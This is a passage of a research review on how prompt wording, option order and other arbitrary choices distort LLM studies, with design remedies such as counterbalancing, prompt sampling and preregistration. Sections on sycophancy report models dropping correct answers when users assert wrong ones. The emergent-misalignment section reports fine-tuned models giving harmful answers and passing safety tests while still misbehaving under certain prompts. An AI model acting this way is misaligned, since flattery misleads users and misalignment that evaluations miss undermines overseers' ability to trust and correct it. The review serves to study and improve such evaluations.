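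A more recent experiment has the same weakness. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) had four small open models play four games for ten rounds, with or without a short message to the other player before each round. In every game, A was the choice that left both players better off if both made it. With messages, players changed their action in 18.9% of rounds, compared with 63.8% without them. They also chose A more often, by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game, and earned higher average payoffs.

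Lorè and colleagues argue that a preference for one letter can't explain the constant switching in games without messages. They're right, because a model biased toward A would keep choosing it, whereas 91.5% of the players based on Qwen 2.5 changed their action after every round. The study's main measure also treats a player who sticks to A and one who sticks to B as equally steady, so it doesn't matter which letter stands for cooperation.

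The rise in A is harder to interpret. Messages may help models find the mutually better choice, or they may only make models settle on one action, which happens to be A because models prefer that letter. We can't tell which from these games, but we could if half of them were run with the letters swapped.

### Labels that feed a statistical test

Many researchers consider it safe to use models to label texts, because labeling is a narrower task than imitating people and often has a right answer. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on the practice and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not address checking the model's labels.

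A model can label text with high accuracy and still produce a false finding if its errors fall mostly in one group. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 1,000 news articles, and exactly 10% of each group criticise the government. The model labels everything correctly except for 40 articles in the first group, which it wrongly marks as critical. It is 98% accurate, but the groups now appear to have rates of 14% and 10%. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the researcher reports a difference that doesn't exist. If the 40 errors had been split evenly between the groups, both rates would have been 12% and no difference would have appeared.

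Baumann and colleagues measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They then wrote 2,361 hypotheses that someone might test with the labels, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Eighteen models labelled the texts at temperature zero, using five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers compared the two conclusions for every combination of hypothesis, model and prompt.

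Baumann and colleagues counted three kinds of wrong conclusion: a significant difference where the human labels show none, no significant difference where the human labels show one, and a significant difference in the wrong direction. The risk is the chance that someone who picks a reasonable configuration at random reaches a wrong conclusion. The first kind of error can occur only when there is no real difference, and the other two only when there is one, so the researchers calculate the risk by adding the three rates and dividing by two.

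| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Wrong direction | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random choice | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The random labels in the last row hide nearly every real difference but rarely create a false one. GPT-4o's labels created false differences more than three times as often, so its mistakes must depend on features that differ between the groups.

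The risk also varied with the task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some judgements of ideology. In one task, some configurations scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy but still had a risk of 50%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was within 10% of the true value only 2.7% of the time.

These figures don't mean that a third of published findings are wrong, because Baumann and colleagues give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, and nobody knows the mix in practice. They also created about half of the hypotheses by splitting texts on a keyword, such as whether a tweet contains "Trump". They count a change in p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 as a wrong conclusion, although it means very little. The risk of a false difference was close to 70% when the human labels gave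 a p-value near 0.05, but it remained substantial for p-values further from 0.05.

The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a limit of 20 tokens per reply left no room for reasoning. Newer models may well do better, but size alone had diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only five points.

### Why prompts can matter so little and so much

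The risk measure applies to an honest researcher who picks one configuration. For someone who tries many, Baumann and colleagues measure feasibility, which counts a wrong conclusion as feasible if at least one configuration produces it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, some configuration found a significant difference. For 98.1% of those with a real difference, some configuration missed it, and for 68.3% some configuration reversed it.

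The chance that at least one configuration gives a false positive depends heavily on how many there are to choose from. With 18 models and at least five prompts, Baumann and colleagues had at least 90 configurations for each hypothesis. Even if each configuration independently had only a 5% chance of a false positive, about 99% of hypotheses would have at least one. When they allowed only the seven best models, the share of hypotheses with at least one false positive fell from 94.4% to 69.7%. That is still high, and a reader who saw only the final configuration would have no reason to suspect a false positive.

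Baumann and colleagues also looked for what predicts a wrong conclusion, and the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variance they could explain. This seems to conflict with the same paper's finding that trying a few prompts with different models can produce almost any result.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher tests ten hypotheses with two prompts. The first prompt gives the wrong conclusion on hypotheses 1 to 5, and the second on hypotheses 6 to 10. Each prompt has a risk of 50%, so knowing which one the researcher used doesn't help to predict an error. Yet for every hypothesis, one of the prompts gives the wrong conclusion, so the feasibility is 100%.

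The 1% figure also covers only whether a prompt included worked examples and whether its instructions were detailed, so it doesn't measure the effect of one paraphrase against another. The analysis accounted for label accuracy separately, so if a better prompt works by making the labels more accurate, that benefit is counted under accuracy rather than under the prompt. All the predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variance, so most of what makes a particular conclusion go wrong remains unexplained. The result does show that writing longer instructions or adding examples won't by itself make the conclusions reliable.

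### What human labels can repair

When people have labelled some of the texts, a researcher's simplest option is to ignore the model and analyse only the human labels. Baumann and colleagues found that doing this with 100 human labels produced a false difference about 10% of the time. Adding the model's labels for all the other texts raised this to between 30% and 38%.

The 100 human labels have less of an advantage than they appear to, because a small sample rarely finds any effect, real or false. Random labels also produce few false findings. The evidence for 1,000 human labels is stronger. Using them alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%, lower than any method that used a model. But this comparison also favours the human labels somewhat. In the smaller datasets, they could make up as much as 70% of the texts behind the reference result, so they were bound to agree with it fairly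 often.

A second option is to use the human labels to correct the model's labels. In the news article example, people could label a random sample and find that the model overstates the share of critical articles in the first group by about 4 percentage points. Subtracting this error would remove the false difference. Baumann and colleagues tested two methods based on this idea, and one reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

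However, the corrected result is much less certain. A sample with 50 articles from the first group would contain about two of the model's mistakes, but it could easily contain none or four. The correction has to allow for this variation, which makes real differences harder to detect. In some cases, the corrected methods missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected labels did. They are therefore better for checking a discovery before announcing it than for making sure nothing has been overlooked.

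The least effective use of human labels was picking the best model for each task, which lowered the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

### Answers that are stable and wrong

Running the same prompt several times takes less work than collecting human labels, but it can't reveal this kind of error. In Riasat's gene-selection study, answers barely varied between runs of a prompt, even when they were wrong.

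When asked for twenty genes from a group near the threshold of significance, GPT-5.2 gave the same list ten times, and only 5 of the 20 genes were in the reference list. Claude Opus 4.5 failed even to pick out all the genes that met a strict threshold, a task the other two models did perfectly. On one prompt, it returned 20 names per run that weren't in the table, which may mean that it never read the table properly. The names looked like real gene names and came back run after run, so a researcher who checked only for consistency would have accepted them.

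## Do tests of a model's values and safety depend on how they are worded?

Some studies test a model to learn about the model itself, such as which political views it expresses, whether it flatters users or whether it gives harmful advice. Researchers have no human answers to compare the results with, and often there is no correct answer. When rewording a question about taxes moves a model's answer from left-wing to right-wing, it is therefore harder to say what went wrong than with a maths problem, where at least one of two different answers must be wrong.

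If a model's answers change with the wording of a test, the model may have no settled value on the matter. Or it may have a stable tendency that the test measures badly, as a faulty scale can give different weights for the same person.

Suppose a researcher asks whether a model agrees with a statement, using 100 wordings, and lists "agree" first in half of them. A model that always picks the first option will agree 50 times. Another model might agree 45 times out of 50 when "agree" comes first and 30 times out of 50 when it comes last. The order affects this model too, but it agrees more than half the time in both orders, which suggests a real leaning.

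A real leaning should also reappear with new wordings and in other tasks, such as writing an essay or making a decision. If the researcher reverses a statement's meaning, the answer should reverse too. A model that agrees with everything would pass the first check but fail the second. A model may well have settled values on some questions and not on others.

### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. It places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to 10. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the test to ten models. When the prompt didn't require them to choose an option, five of the models together gave at most one valid answer across all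 62 statements. Most invalid replies explained that an AI has no opinions, and many gave arguments for both sides.

Most earlier studies had forced the models to choose an option. Röttger and colleagues tried increasingly forceful prompts, the strongest of which said the user's grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. The GPT-3.5 models mostly picked an option, but the GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers.

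They then tried ten paraphrases of the question on two of the more compliant models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. These two positions are further apart than those the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every paraphrase. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B on 14.

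The answer format also mattered. When the models wrote freely, for example in a blog post, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing with 19 statements, and Mistral with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The test mixes statements from different political sides, so a change in political views would probably have shifted answers in both directions. It seems more likely that the multiple-choice format encouraged the models to agree.

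*GYROval* describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Some of the questionnaires' items point in opposite directions, as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties" would. Scores on the two kinds of item had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between +0.61 and +0.81 in models, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with its opposite. On a questionnaire whose items all point the same way, this habit would look like a strong and consistent trait.

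In a replication titled *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight newer models, from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages and with 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other choices. As in the earlier work, most models were left-libertarian on average, but their coordinates moved considerably with the language, the instructions, the answer format and whether the model reasoned in free text before it chose.

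When scores are averaged over option orders, a model that answers at random or always picks the first option ends up at the exact centre, so it looks moderate. Debevc and colleagues warn that this may be why the smallest models scored close to the centre. In a single run, however, random answers can look like a political leaning. Under the scoring rule the team reconstructed, such answers would typically land about 2 points from the centre on the economic axis.

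### Cultural values and the worth of a life

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone trying to decide which country a model resembles could easily get a different answer by changing the format.

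Khan and colleagues also re-examined a widely discussed finding by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made models choose which of two groups of people to save and concluded that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured people from some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

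This undermines the claim of a deep bias, but doesn't quite show that GPT-4o has no preference. The ranking on the four-point scale held up in comparisons made in both orders, so position alone can't explain it. GPT-4o may have a weak leaning that appears only when it has to choose between options it otherwise rates equally. How much that matters depends on whether anyone will force the model to choose. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a model is deployed also shifts its preferences between countries, which is another reason not to treat one ranking as a fixed property of the model.

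Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models on ten questions that sociologists use to place countries on a map of cultural values. For each model and question, they calculated

(spread across repeats + spread across wordings) ÷ spread across models

where each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%, so the noise was often larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

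A high ratio means that a question doesn't distinguish between the models, but each model may still have a settled view. If all twelve held the same view, the spread across models would be tiny, and even slight noise would push the ratio above 1. Counting changed answers can also exaggerate the effect of wording. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer, but the standard deviation was only 1.23, so most of the changes must have been small.

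All ten models that answered enough questions landed in the self-expression half of the map, as GPT models had in an earlier study. However, the prompts told each model that it was a human being, so its answers may reflect how it represents an average person rather than any values of its own.

### Does the model give in to the user?

Tests of safety have the same problem. One common test measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user says. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in six African languages. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up in English by naming a wrong option, either as a possibility or as the correct answer. They used three phrasings. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the models chose the wrong option when the follow-up presented it as correct.

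| Named as a possibility | Named as correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Candidate answer: X." | "Correct answer: X." | 42.5 |
| "A possible answer is X." | "The correct answer is X." | 28.5 |
| "Consider X as the candidate answer." | "Treat X as the correct answer." | 20.1 |

A researcher using only the first phrasing would have reported twice as large an effect as a researcher using only the third. All three phrasings are reasonable ways to test the same idea, although "treat X as the correct answer" is an order and the other two are claims.

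Asking the model to check the answer independently mattered as much as the phrasing. This request halved the share of wrong choices after a suggestion, from 54% to 27%, but lowered it only from 75% to 67% after a firm claim. Adding this seemingly harmless request therefore nearly doubled the measured effect of asserting the wrong answer rather than suggesting it, from 20.5 to 40.2 percentage points.

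The largest change came from a separate test with follow-ups in the models' test languages. In Twi, a language of Ghana, Qwen3-8B switched to the wrong answer on 34 of 48 questions (70.8%) with the original wording and on 2 (4.2%) with a paraphrase. That drop is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one model in one language.

A model that guessed its first answer has no good reason to resist a hint, so not every switch is sycophancy. The models got only 34% of the original questions right, when guessing among four options would get 25%. If they guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, about two thirds of their correct answers were lucky. To check whether lucky guesses explained the effect, Awuni and colleagues looked at the 611 cases in which a model was right again after they reordered the options. The effect was slightly larger in those cases, at 34.8 points compared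 with an average of 30.4, so lucky guesses don't account for it.

The effect went in the same direction for every phrasing and every model, and ranged from 9.2 points for Afrique-Llama-8B to 47.0 for Qwen3-8B, so we can be fairly confident that a firm claim sways these models more than a suggestion does. The average of 30.4 points is much less certain, because it would probably change with three other phrasings.

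In mid-2026 a small team tested 14 models with a wider range of rewordings. They took seven prompts designed to test honesty, attempts to persuade and sycophancy, and had a model rewrite them in 26 ways. These ranged from typos and formatting to changes of tone, sentiment and framing. The team expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to be more consistent, but found no clear evidence of either.

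Presenting the request as hypothetical was the only kind of change that had a consistent effect. It raised sycophancy scores, especially in a few weak Llama models, but it is also one of the changes most likely to alter what the prompt means. On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed nearly every model's score more than repeating it did. The evidence from the other two tests was weaker. The team ran each rewording only four times per prompt, with two or three prompts per test. With two prompts, that gives eight runs and a standard error of about 18 percentage points for a behaviour that occurs half the time, so the team could easily have missed moderate effects on a particular model.

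### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment. Some researchers think it happens because the model takes on an evil character, which would presumably appear under most prompts. Wyse and colleagues argued in 2025 that some of this apparently broad misalignment is instead a response to cues in the prompt.

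Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on the prompt. Before the harmful training, they measured how close a model's internal state on each of 822 test prompts was to its typical state on the training examples. After the training, answers to the closer prompts tended to be more harmful. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, though averaging the prompts in groups of up to 20 probably made it stronger. Models that they simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

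Even meaningless additions to a prompt seemed to affect how harmful a model's answers were. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of eight questions by adding random tokens to the end, then had another model score 30 answers to each version for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The gap between a question's highest and lowest average scores was 51 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. Much of that could be luck. If half of a model's answers scored 0 and half scored 100, the highest and lowest of 200 such averages would differ by about 50 points even if the prompts were identical. But luck can't explain all of it, because a measure of the original model's internal state, fitted on other prompts, partly predicted which additions would raise the score.

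The trained models have a real tendency to do harm under certain prompts. An average over many wordings would describe this tendency poorly, and for safety the worst prompts may matter more than the average. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on three treatments, such as further training on harmless data, that reduced misalignment in standard tests. Some of the misalignment came back when the prompt contained certain cues. A model can therefore pass a safety test and still be unsafe under a prompt that the test didn't include.

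How misaligned a model appears also depends on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the usual misalignment rate changes with the judge, the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned and the choice of prompts. Two models with similar rates can also misbehave in quite different ways. Training data can skew results too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

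### Preferences that hold across rewordings

Many value judgements stay the same when the wording changes. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, made the same kinds of change to questions with right answers and to questions about values. They tested models from four families at temperature zero. The table shows the average share of a question's versions that received the model's most common answer.

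| Change | Questions with right answers | Questions about values |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 94% | 93% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 94% | 89% |
| New option labels | 83% | 77% |
| Layout | 87% | 74% |
| Order of options | 49% | 33% |

Value questions were less stable throughout than questions with right answers. Synonyms and paraphrases had little effect on either kind, but changing the order of the options had a much larger one. Stability after reordering looks surprisingly low even for questions with right answers, which may partly reflect how the researchers matched up answers after moving the options. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the instability comes from a poor test, because moving an option doesn't change what the question is about.

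*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how training on different mixtures of opinions changed a model's agreement with various statements. In most cases, reversing the order of the options reversed the direction of the change. A study that used only one order could have concluded that the training made a model more favourable to a view, when the other order would have shown it becoming less favourable.

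Models' decisions in realistic scenarios seem to depend less on wording than their answers to values questionnaires do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested the same models on both, with five wordings of each prompt. The standard deviation across wordings was 9.3% of the average score for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the decisions. The consistency of the decisions suggests that the models have some settled values.

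*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) provides the best evidence for stable preferences because it tested changes in meaning as well as wording. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between two courses of action in medical cases. The researchers reworded the phrases that carried ethical weight, replacing between a fifth and all of the words. In a control condition, they reversed the meaning of those phrases, so that a patient who had wanted treatment A now wanted treatment B. The share of changed decisions rose sharply only in the control condition, as expected if the models were responding to the patient's wishes rather than the wording.

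Political leanings can also stay stable during a conversation. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models role-played four-stage scenarios, and no model's average position moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. This tests stability during a conversation, not across wordings, and an average over 20 scenarios can hide large changes within each one.

Other evidence of stability is weaker than it looks. *GYROval* had 20 models choose between two defensible actions in 224 scenarios. The average share of secular or self-directed choices rose from 57% when a model acted for a user to 80% when it judged someone else's behaviour. The models' ranking was more stable, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in all four roles. But the secular or self-directed choice was the second option in about 92% of the scenarios whose direction the researchers could classify. They never swapped the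 order in the main test, so a model that prefers the second option, whatever it says, would have ranked high in every role.

Even a preference that survives rewording may not carry over to a different task. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and in long ones. Another study, which *GYROval* summarises, compared 14 models' answers to a values questionnaire with how they completed everyday situations in free text. The median rank correlation was 0.04, so for a typical model, the questionnaire barely predicted which values would appear in its writing.

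## How can a study be designed so that an arbitrary choice does not decide its result?

Researchers can stop any one arbitrary choice from deciding a study's result by testing several alternatives, averaging the results, and committing to a plan before they see the answers. Running one prompt hundreds of times helps much less.

### A working procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model advises employees to report a colleague's minor misconduct. The study has 240 short dilemmas, each with the options "report it" and "let it go". In one run, the model answers all 240, and the score is the percentage in which it chooses "report it".

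1. List the arbitrary choices. Here they include the wording, the order and labels of the options, the model version, the temperature, the rule for reading an answer, and the treatment of refusals.
2. Measure run-to-run variation before anything else. Run one prompt five or ten times without changing it, and calculate the standard deviation of the scores.
3. Run a small pilot that varies the choices on the list, and keep varying the ones that matter.
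4. Counterbalance order and labels. With two orders and two labellings there are four versions, so each gets 60 of the dilemmas, and the versions rotate between runs.
5. Leave shuffling and random assignment to an ordinary program, since models are bad at both.
6. Fix the configurations and the analysis before the main run.
7. Report the result of every configuration, including the ones that spoil the story.

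The pilot is necessary because the choice that matters most differs from study to study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the error in an average score by source. In a safety test where other models judged the replies, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and wording by itself for less than 0.5%, though another 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the same wording. On MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% came from the selection of questions and only 2.7% from wording.

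A pilot can also save money. In the safety test, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating everything eight times cost 120 times as much as the one-judge, one-prompt design and cut the error by only another 5%.

Results for some choices on the list, such as the model and the temperature, are better reported separately than averaged. Researchers usually pick these on purpose, and an average over temperatures of 0 and 1 describes a setting that nobody uses.

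### How many prompts, and how many runs of each?

Suppose the researcher writes K prompts and runs each one n times. Write σ(prompt) for the standard deviation between the prompts' long-run average scores, and σ(run) for the standard deviation between runs of the same prompt. Then

variance of the mean = σ²(prompt)/K + σ²(run)/(Kn)

and the standard error is the square root of this. The first term doesn't contain n, so repeating a prompt can't reduce the error that comes from its wording. Only more prompts can.

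With standard deviations of 6 points between prompts and 3 between runs, the formula gives:

| Design | Variance from prompts | Variance from runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run | 36 | 9 | 6.7 |
| 1 prompt, 100 runs | 36 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| 20 prompts, 5 runs each | 1.8 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| 100 prompts, 1 run each | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.7 |

The last three designs all take 100 runs. With a single prompt, doing 100 runs instead of one lowers the standard error by only 0.7 points. The researcher would probably not notice, because the standard error calculated from the spread of the 100 scores would be 3/√100, or 0.3 points, which is a twentieth of the real figure.

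If only runs cost money, the best design is always one run of as many prompts as possible. But someone has to write and check each prompt. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) derives the best number of repeats for the problems in a coding test, and the same algebra works for prompts:

n = (σ(run)/σ(prompt)) × √(cost of a prompt/cost of a run)

If a prompt uses as much of the budget as 100 runs, then n = (3/6) × 10 = 5, which matches the 20-prompt design in the table.

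The researcher can estimate both standard deviations from the pilot. Each prompt's average score still contains some run-to-run noise, so the researcher has to subtract σ²(run)/n from the variance of those averages, where n is the number of runs per prompt. If σ²(run) is 9 and five runs per prompt give averages with a variance of 37.8, then σ²(prompt) is 37.8 − 9/5 = 36. With one run per prompt, the researcher can't separate the two sources of variance, but can still estimate the standard error of the mean by dividing the standard deviation of the K scores by √K.

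*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) found that its main measures of a model's values were already fairly stable after three runs. But across paraphrases of the prompt, GPT-5.1's average answers to the same items had a rank correlation of only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

Adding questions doesn't remove the error from wording either. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of replies, Messing used one judge with one prompt and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals. The intervals worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the right value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

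A study that compares two models should give both the same prompts. A wording that raises both scores by six points then leaves the difference between them unchanged, which is why *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends paired comparisons. Pairing helps more when prompts affect both models similarly. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, prompt effects common to all the models made up 36% of the variance in originality, and effects specific to one model made up 12%, so pairing would remove about three quarters of the error due to prompts. It may remove much less of the error due to formatting, since Sclar and colleagues found that a format that hurt one model was only slightly more likely than chance to hurt another.

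### Choosing a fair sample of prompts

The formula assumes that the K prompts are a fair sample of the reasonable ways to ask the question. If they aren't, the standard error describes a narrower set of prompts than the one the researcher cares about.

Asking a model for 20 paraphrases is the easiest way to get a sample of wordings, but the sample may be a poor one. Romanou and colleagues suggest two reasons why GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered scores so little. A model may standardise the language when it rewrites a question, and text written by a model may be easier for models to process. Either effect would make wording seem to matter less than it does for questions that people write.

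The calculated standard error can be much too small. Suppose half of the variance between reasonable prompts (18 of the 36 in the example above) comes from features that all of a model's paraphrases share, such as a formal tone. The 20 paraphrases differ only in the other half, so the researcher calculates a standard error of 1.0 point. Averaging over the paraphrases does not reduce the shared half, so the true standard error is 4.4 points.

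A better sample of prompts might come from earlier studies, real users' messages, or several colleagues who each write prompts from the same brief without seeing one another's. A model can still suggest additions.

Researchers also have to remove prompts that change the question or make a right answer impossible. Sadrieh filtered a public collection of human-written templates by hand for the experiments in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. One template read "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and the only accepted answer was "other location". No model could guess that label, so keeping the template would have exaggerated the effect of wording.

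Deciding which prompts to exclude can change a study's conclusion. One of the five MMLU prompts that Messing tried left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off as a result. Messing excluded that prompt. Keeping it and marking those replies wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion seems right for a test of knowledge, but a researcher who decides what to exclude after seeing the scores adds another arbitrary choice. Researchers should set the rule before they see the scores. It should require every prompt to keep the same task, answer format and scoring, and to give the model enough information to answer.

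Sampling is unnecessary when only one prompt matters, as when a company has already settled on the prompt for its product.

### Committing to a plan

Averaging doesn't help if a researcher tries several sets of prompts and publishes only the most convenient one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested models for anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that agree, report "consistent evidence" across them, and leave out the rest.

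Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis with a date before collecting the data. For the misconduct study, a registered plan could look like this:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name and planned dates |
| Prompts | Full text of all 20, with the rule for order and labels |
| Settings | Temperature 1, at most 500 tokens |
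| Reading the answer | The last line must name one of the two options |
| Unreadable replies | Rerun once, then exclude and report the number; drop a model if more than half fail |
| Main result | Average share of "report it" over all prompts, with a 95% interval |
| Pilot history | Prompts and models already tried, and what they showed |

Naming one main result matters because a study with 20 prompts could otherwise run 20 separate tests. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers state in advance which tests they will count together when they correct for multiple comparisons. It also suggests registering the study in stages, so that researchers can still develop the prompts. Vaccaro also allows changes if researchers first set a rule for each one, such as using harder questions if accuracy in the pilot is above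 90%.

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because cost no longer discourages researchers from trying every version. That is a fair reply, but a researcher can still try every version first, register the one that worked best, and lie about the pilot.

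Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register a study before the model it will use is released, so that they can't choose prompts by their results on that model. Researchers develop the prompts on current models, register them with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the study on the first qualifying model released. In the period studied, the median wait would have been about ten days.

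They tested this on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, though neither day was lower on average. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, they counted a false effect if a model flagged at least 3% of the reviews or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. When a false effect appeared, the next model failed to repeat it in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

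In the diary task, only about a quarter of all results crossed the 53% line, so about three quarters of the false effects would have disappeared even if successive models had nothing in common. The method is therefore useful for filtering out chance results, but the diary task doesn't show that it stops a prompt that misleads every model. In the review task, false effects carried over about twice as often as they occurred overall, so some configurations may mislead several models in a row. The method also suits labelling better than studies of a particular model, because those studies can't switch to the model's successor.

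Researchers disagree about how much to report about the prompts they tried. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) calls it unrealistic to list every prompt attempted, and instead asks researchers to explain how they arrived at the final prompt and how each change affected the output. That seems reasonable for wordings someone tried briefly in a chat window. For prompts run on the study's own data, a program can save every prompt and reply automatically, so including a full list in an appendix takes almost no extra work.

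*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) introduced GUIDE-LLM, a standard form that journals can use for reporting the basics of a study. A panel of 80 researchers developed it. A checklist makes a study easier to repeat, but it can't rule out that the researchers chose their prompt for the result it gave. A chart of every configuration's result, sorted by size, makes it harder to mislead readers by accident and shows whether a few prompts produced the whole effect.

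### Making the model steadier

Researchers can also try to reduce the effect of wording instead of averaging over it. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to do this on eight open models with at most 9 billion parameters. The tests covered 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten prompt formats for each task. The table compares three methods with an ordinary prompt containing two worked examples.

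| Method | Models with a significantly smaller spread (best minus worst format) | Accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating the probabilities | 6 of 8 | Higher | Fails when one answer is far more common |
| Averaging probabilities over formats | 4 of 8 | Lower | One extra run per format |
| Further training on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher | Needs labelled examples of similar tasks |

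Calibration corrects for a format that makes one answer more likely on every question. For each possible answer, it averages the log probability over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from the log probability on each question. If a format raises the log probability of "yes" by the same amount on every question, it raises the average by that amount too, so the subtraction removes the effect.

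But the average for "yes" also rises when "yes" is usually correct, and subtracting it then removes real information. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct 90% of the time, calibration, which had done slightly better than the ordinary prompt, did worse. Calibration is therefore risky for finding something rare, such as threats among ordinary messages.

Averaging probabilities lowered accuracy because a single bad format could lower the average. A majority vote is less vulnerable to this, and it works on commercial models that don't return their probabilities. On ten of the tasks, voting reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with accuracy essentially unchanged.

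Seleznyov and colleagues also recommend reading answers from the model's probabilities, because scores for written answers varied more between formats. They accepted a written answer only if it matched the correct one exactly, so unreadable answers may explain much of that variation. When Hua and colleagues had a judge read the replies, scores for written answers varied less between formats than scores based on probabilities.

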